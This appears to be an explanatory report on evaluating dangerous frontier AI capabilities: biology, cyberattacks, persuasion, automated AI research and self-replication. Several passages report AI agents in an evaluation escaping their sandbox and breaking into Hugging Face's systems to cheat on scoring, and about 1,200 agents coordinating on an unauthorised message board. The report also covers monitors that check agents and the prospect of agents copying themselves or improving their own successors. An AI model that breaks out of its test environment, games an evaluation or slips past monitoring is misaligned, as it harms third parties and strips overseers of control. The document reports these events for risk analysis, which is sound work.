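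Each tripwire comes with an outline of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For persuasion, campaign experts would design the best AI-based campaign they could. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or to traditional methods and compare the cost per changed vote. Testers can also design tests that are easier to run, covering skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that fails one of these would probably fail the limit eval too, but a pass is much weaker evidence of how it would do on the limit eval. Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility of danger if a model passes the limit eval, because no harder test could rule it out.

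Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) works further back, to the smaller skills a model must have before it can acquire or use a more dangerous one. In the fraud example, a model that can't keep a false identity consistent for a day can't do so for six weeks. Apollo wants developers to arrange these precursory capabilities in zones that lead towards a limit, and to tell government AI institutes about each capability as soon as they identify it, before they release the model. It also suggests that companies use these capabilities as finer-grained tripwires, so that they start preparing well before a model reaches the limit.

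The warning is reliable only if the skill is actually necessary. A gang could get round a model's poor memory by storing notes on each victim in an ordinary database, and the model's failure on a memory test would then wrongly reassure evaluators. The warning is also more useful for some skills than for others. Every frontier model can write fluently, so all of them would trigger a warning based on fluency.

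### Starting from abilities, or from a fixed list of risks

Shevlane and colleagues started instead from what models might be able to do, and listed nine dangerous capabilities. Such a list is quick to use, but its entries are broad. "Deception" could describe a model that bluffs well at poker or one that can deceive a fraud victim for six weeks. Testers who work back from an outcome can identify which kind of deception matters, how long it has to succeed and what else the deceiver would need.

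Starting from a list of abilities lets testers notice an unexpected skill before anyone has imagined a catastrophe that would require it. Meta also does some of this, running threat-modelling exercises when a model's new capabilities might create novel risks. Karnofsky likewise began with four familiar areas (chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and autonomy) and looked for credible threats within each. In practice, developers and researchers combine this approach with working back from a catastrophe.

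The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers less choice about which risks to assess. Signatories must always assess the four risks it names, including harmful manipulation, even if they consider the threat model weak. OpenAI, by contrast, could remove persuasion from its own framework because it had written the criteria. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks and write scenarios for those they identify. This search leaves more to their discretion, and a company has little incentive to discover a risk that would bring it new duties.

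### Harm that many systems cause together

All these approaches look for ways a particular model could contribute to a catastrophe. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object that this leaves out harm that builds up as many systems enter important areas of life. Their examples include large-scale discrimination, widespread job losses and the decline of democratic norms. Their first draft relied on capability-based categories, but they broadened it after policy developments and workshops with outside experts.

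Other scholars have taken the objection further. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system ever attacks anyone. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse.

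Threat modelling works badly for harms that many models cause together, because it assesses one model at a time. Suppose twenty companies sell models that make hiring decisions, and together these models shut a large group of people out of work. Withdrawing any one model would change almost nothing, because employers would switch to the other nineteen. A tester who asks whether each model substantially contributes to the harm could therefore answer "no" for all twenty. The criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable makes the problem worse, because it can exclude a slow harm before anyone traces it back to the capabilities that enable it.

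Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which is that a model often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put more of the defence outside the model, such as in email filters. Threat modelling can accommodate much of this, because its last step is to identify the barriers that remain, which in the fraud example were the banks. CSIS similarly recommends protecting remaining barriers, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, as well as restricting models.

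Companies answer the objection about gradual harm by saying that they deal with it elsewhere. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly remediable, and assigns them to its other safety processes. This makes sense if slow harm gives people time to respond, as when a society investigates biased hiring and changes the law, which it could not do to recall a pathogen. But it depends on courts, voters and regulators still being able to correct the problem when it becomes obvious, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken those institutions. If they are right, the harms that companies leave to other processes will become harder to remedy as they grow.

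A more ambitious reply is to work back from an earlier failure instead of the final harm. Meta already does this for loss of control, where it considers many of the eventual harms impossible to foresee. It starts from the point at which people can no longer evaluate a model before release or monitor it in operation, and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. Analysts could do the same for social institutions, starting from the point at which courts can no longer review automated decisions or a government can no longer function without its AI suppliers. The method could then cover gradual harm. However, the warning signs would mostly be facts about adoption and dependence, such as the share of decisions that officials still check, and no test of a single model could reveal them.

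Threat modelling also depends on someone imagining the outcome, and Meta acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. An analyst who began with criminals or hostile states would have been unlikely to foresee an attack aimed at a better test score. OpenAI had nevertheless identified the relevant capabilities without having to predict why a model would use them. In its 2025 framework, it warned that models with advanced cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxing and monitoring.

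## Capabilities that help people attack: biology, cyber and persuasion

After threat modelling, evaluators can test whether a model removes an obstacle that now stops attackers. Researchers have tried to do this for biological weapons by running a laboratory trial with beginners, for hacking by letting models attack simulated networks on their own, and for persuasion by setting AI against expert humans in thousands of conversations.

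### Biology and chemistry

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, practical skill, materials and a place to work. Frontier models already contain much of the knowledge, and they outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. It is less clear whether their answers enable a beginner to succeed in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers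 switched off. Everyone worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped beginners complete the sequence, but nine successes are too few to rule out that it helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

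After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though under their model the probability of some benefit was 85.5%. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

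How far these results apply to the models of late 2026 depends on why the beginners failed. One reason was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that newer models may make less often. The beginners also lacked practical technique, which improved written advice would do less to fix. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to show than to describe. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so even the 2025 models might have helped a practised user more.

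Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of frontier risk. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to beginners using models from mid-2025, not to later models or trained scientists. But the trial was easier than a real attack in that the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything and make the whole process work.

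The British government had described a larger benefit two months earlier. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. This was a headline finding of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models. Both findings can be true if AI helps beginners with individual procedures, such as growing cells, but rarely helps them complete a whole sequence of procedures.

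Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns novel ones, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's policy. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and then use it.

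Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same CB-1 judgement about the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. The trial's participants were roughly the people CB-1 describes, but most of the models they used were a year older than Opus 5, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic also has reason to be cautious, because wrongly leaving the protections off could do far more harm than wrongly putting them on.

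Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June 2026 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of the company's system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also believed that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model can give that much help and still fall short of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the definition used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. To reach CB-2 under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it could matter a great deal, because a model might save an expert team years of work without being able to replace those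 specialists.

Anthropic concluded that its next model, Mythos 5.1, was also below CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the company relies heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of their own about whether AI supplies the rare expertise that an advanced weapons team lacks. They have even less about chemistry, which the trial did not cover and which Anthropic assesses together with biology.

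### Cyberattacks

To take over a company's network, an attacker has to learn how it is laid out, find flaws, obtain passwords and move from one machine to another. Software has long helped with individual steps, but few people can carry out dozens of them in sequence and adapt when one fails, and this shortage has limited attackers.

AISI tests whether a model can do this alone by giving it access to a simulated network, or cyber range. One such range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude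 Opus 4.6.

A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. However, these networks were easy targets because they had no security staff or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

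AISI also measures how quickly this ability is growing, using an 80% time horizon like METR's but for narrow hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

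The direction is more certain than the exact rate. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. But AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and experts had estimated the length of most tasks without timing anyone. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), because without a limit the newest models succeeded too often to measure.

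The Last Ones was also too easy to show whether models could defeat stronger defences, so AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much better security and no planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. AISI had expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026.

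AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Mathur gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still serve an attacker very well.

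The test left out much of what protects a real company. OpenAI's safeguards and one of Windows' protections were off, and no human team was watching the network. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks the newest models can probably break into some British organisations unaided.

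Results are more mixed on real software. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges that use real systems, two and a half times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, but left 62% unsolved. Attackers are already using AI against governments. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks show that criminals or states find AI useful, but they don't show that the attackers would have failed without it.

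Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, and they have some advantages over attackers. They can read their own source code and search it openly, and once a software company repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the repair is safe from that flaw. But an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has not repaired.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on timing. If defenders get a powerful model some months before attackers do, they can close a flaw in time only if they find it, repair it and install the repair everywhere within those months. This is easy for a web browser that updates itself, but impossible for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated for six years.

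Open-weight models put a rough limit on *L*. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro had cyber skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027, so defenders may have a year or less to prepare. Attackers who steal a model or get past its safeguards could have the ability sooner. Haigh advises organisations to repair exposed systems within hours and to disconnect old ones they cannot maintain.

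Defenders also need access to the models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had been refusing requests from many of them. In August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. Developers can't easily offer everyone the defensive skills without the offensive ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that AISI sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

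AI can now do skilled work that used to limit attackers, at least against networks that nobody is watching closely. That is a reason to treat the ability as dangerous, as OpenAI did when it placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level. It is still unclear whether cyberattacks will do more damage overall. Organisations that repair flaws quickly could end up safer than before, while slower ones could become much easier to attack. The danger of catastrophe is greatest where old, poorly maintained systems run something essential, such as a water supply.

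### Persuasion

Political campaigns face the same shortage of labour as the fraud gang in the earlier example. They can send a million leaflets cheaply, but they cannot easily find enough good speakers to have a million conversations. AI could end this shortage if it persuades as well as a skilled person does.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

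AI was more persuasive than every group of people in the experiments, including professional canvassers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points on the 100-point scale | AI's lead over them |
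|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance.

AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also poor at recognising when their partner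 said something false. A dishonest campaign would therefore lose little persuasive power by using a model that invents facts.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by 6.6 pence. AI can therefore affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when very little money is at stake.

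Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about donating to the charity.

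OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, months before these experiments began, because of how it defines severe harm. A manipulated election might not cause deaths or financial damage on the scale that OpenAI requires, and voters can sometimes reverse the result at the next election. The EU Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation because it follows the broader European definition of systemic risk, and Google DeepMind also assesses it. People could therefore disagree about whether a developer should track persuasion even if they agree about what a model can do.

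The newer evidence favours including manipulation, but not decisively. Researchers can measure the ability, and AI has passed a demanding human standard, so there is a good case that persuasion now meets OpenAI's criteria of being plausible, measurable and net new. The evidence that it could cause severe harm is much weaker, because the experiments measured modest changes of opinion among paid volunteers, and most of the change disappeared within months.

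A hypothetical election illustrates the obstacles to causing a political catastrophe with this ability. Suppose 10 million people vote and the winner leads by 50,000. About 25,000 people would have to switch sides to change the result. If one conversation in 100 changes a vote, a campaign needs 2.5 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, these would take about 1,500 people working full time for ten weeks. AI could hold all these conversations at once, but the campaign would still have to get a quarter of the voters to spend 14 minutes in a text conversation about politics. Rival campaigns could also use AI.

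Attention is less of an obstacle when the target is a small group. Someone who wanted to influence a central bank or a military command would need only a few people to keep talking to an AI system, perhaps for months. The Code's category of harmful manipulation covers this case too. Hackenburg and colleagues tested strangers in single conversations, so their results are of little use for predicting how experienced officials would respond to a persuasive system they consulted every day. Repeated conversations might also make the effects last longer, and the researchers recommend studying this next.

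### How the three capabilities compare

| Capability | Step that now stops attackers | Best evidence | What remains outside AI's reach | How disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Beginners lack practical skill; expert teams lack rare specialists | Hong and colleagues found 5.2% success with AI and 6.6% without; Anthropic's own judgements on expert teams | Materials, facilities and hands-on practice | Highly, because the trial was small and used 2025 models |
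| Cyberattacks | Too few people can carry out a long attack | Two models solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run | Reliably evading an alert security team, which no test has yet shown | Little on the ability; highly on whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Persuasion | Too few skilled people to hold millions of conversations | Hackenburg and colleagues found AI ahead of every group of human experts | People's attention, and effects that last | Little on short text conversations; highly on whether the harm is severe |

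## Capabilities that could weaken human control: AI research and independent action

Two AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe even if nobody wants to cause harm, whereas biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns normally begin with someone who does. AI systems that do AI research could produce more capable successors faster than people learn to control them. AI systems that can act independently, for example by breaking into computers and copying themselves, could do damage that no user asked for. Automated research also makes every other dangerous capability arrive sooner, because better training methods tend to improve a model's biology and hacking along with its other skills.

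### Partial automation and recursive self-improvement

AI research is partly automated when AI does some of the work, such as writing code or running experiments, while people choose the questions and decide what to do with the results. In one scenario of partial automation that Anthropic published in June 2026, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more while humans still set its direction. Anthropic believes it is on this path, according to The Decoder.

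In full recursive self-improvement, AI builds its own successors with no human involvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that this loop can run through a whole research operation, not only through a single program that rewrites its own code, provided that the improvements from one round help to produce the next. Evidence that AI is doing more of the research is not enough to show that such a loop exists.

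How much of the research AI does is also a separate question from how fast the research progresses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues even if the developer adds no staff or computing power. Full automation might not produce one, because discoveries could become harder to make as quickly as AI gets better at making them. Conversely, progress could speed up a great deal while people still direct the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility.

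### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic rates AI's role in its research on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk, and that there is no standard method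 for such measurements.

The index doesn't measure speed. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little speed if those tasks weren't slowing it down. In a separate estimate in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The system card for its later model Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the speedup as 1.7 times.

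The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing staff and studying data on unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

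METR also gave reasons the estimate might be too high. Its main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a road map for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

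Anthropic's private estimate of the acceleration in August was closer to METR's than its public wording suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of its Risk Report and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to a large acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

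OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. The company's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

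### A test of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a harder task. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

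The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the study's collaborators, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes when the researchers gave it one of the two questions.

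Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were judging, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving known scores, the agents' poor judgement would slow progress much less.

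### Why these findings are compatible

Anthropic's index, OpenAI's claim and METR's estimate all concern work that people supervise or tasks with a clear measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could choose a good line of inquiry and abandon a bad one. All four findings could come from a company where people make those choices and AI does much of the resulting work. Benchmarks show the same contrast. On CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

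Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but even if they were accurate, the overall acceleration could be only twofold. Suppose AI speeds up 60% of a project twelvefold, and the other 40% is waiting for experiments and human decisions. The project now takes 0.6/12 + 0.4 = 0.45 of its former time, so the team finishes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the team would finish only 2.5 times as fast, a limit described by Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to write more code than people could easily review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

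### Self-replication and the Hugging Face incident

An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would be harder to stop if it could copy itself. To do so, it would need to obtain its own parameters, find computers powerful enough to run them, pay for or steal the computing time, and keep the copies running. AISI tests models on these skills in controlled settings, where success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

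That increase has a large effect on long tasks, because every step has to succeed. If replication took four steps and a system had an independent 5% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts. At 60%, it would do so about once in eight. Real attempts would face obstacles that a controlled test leaves out, such as security teams and the size of the model. But an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have to steal its own parameters, because they are already available to download.

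These tests measure what a model can do when asked to replicate. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, is evidence that agents sometimes act without being asked. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR concluded that the main aim of the attack seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

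The attack happened between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. This was a temporary failure of oversight, far short of a permanent loss of control, but it shows that agents can do serious damage in pursuit of a trivial goal and that their developer may be slow to notice.

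Automated research makes such failures harder to prevent because it requires developers to run large numbers of agents on their own systems. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month, it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. People reviewed only about 50 of the most serious cases a week, so human oversight at this scale depends mostly on automated monitors working.

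### Does automated research deserve the strictest limit?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. AI is becoming able to do the work that sets the pace of AI progress.
2. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner, so progress could accelerate sharply.
3. Faster progress would bring other dangerous capabilities before people had prepared for them.
4. People might notice the acceleration too late to stop it, so they need to set a limit beforehand.

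The main objection to the first premise is that experiments and computing power may limit how fast AI research advances. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A brilliant AI researcher might choose better experiments, but would still have to wait for the results. Some new methods may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, which need more chips and electricity.

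METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that on a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That extrapolation is weak because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and full self-improvement would also require the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

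Cunningham and colleagues provide the best test of the second premise. They ask whether a small gain in AI capability leads, through better research, to a further gain at least as large. The answer depends on three quantities:

- *r* is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. A more efficient algorithm needs less computing power to reach the same capability. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1.
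- *s* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- *k* is how strongly the index responds to algorithmic efficiency. It is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The acceleration sustains itself if *r* × *s* × *k* is greater than 1. With these values, *s* would have to exceed about 15%.

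To estimate *s*, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude Opus 4.8 and a model released in February 2025, when AI's benefit was close to zero. The result is about 9% per point, and they think even this is probably too high because the engineers overestimated their gains.

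With feedback at that level, each point of progress would lead to another 0.59 points (6.5 × 0.09), which would lead to another 0.34, and so on, with the total approaching 2.4 points. Feedback could therefore more than double progress and still fade if the developer stopped adding staff and computing power. A twofold acceleration like the one METR found is not a sign that self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

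The calculation is rough, and the feedback seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But an acceleration could begin and then stall. For example, if a program already runs at half the maximum speed its hardware allows, AI can at most double that speed. The time needed to train and test each new model also slows the loop, a delay that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its calculations.

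The third premise doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. If the next two years of progress took one year, hospitals would have half as long to replace vulnerable equipment, and legislators half as long to pass laws. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

AI agents might speed up safety research too, because the same agents that improve a model can look for its flaws, build tests for it and monitor other agents. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety. Within the portion used for AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. The company calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

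This reply is partly right, but safety work may not speed up as much as other research. Agents do best on tasks a computer can score, and it is easier to score how well a model programs than to establish whether it would behave well in an untested situation. Many safeguards also depend on people outside AI companies, and faster research would not make a parliament or a hospital act faster.

The Hugging Face incident supports the fourth premise, because OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after the damage. Anthropic's redactions support it too, because outsiders could not have measured the acceleration without the company's private data. But neither shows that the right limit is a ban on automated research. Much AI research is ordinary programming, and a ban broad enough to stop dangerous acceleration could also stop developers from using AI to find and fix dangerous flaws in their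 models. A narrower rule could require people to approve each new training run and keep enough control to halt it, which would allow partial automation but forbid full recursive self-improvement. But it would do less than a ban to slow an acceleration that people had approved one step at a time.

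## How much capability is too much: setting a threshold

A threshold sets in advance the point at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Most frontier developers use capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and size of the harm, for example by capping the expected deaths a model may add each year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level.

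### Why risk is the better principle and capability the easier test

Other dangerous industries already limit risk directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this, and operators whose risk falls between the two must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

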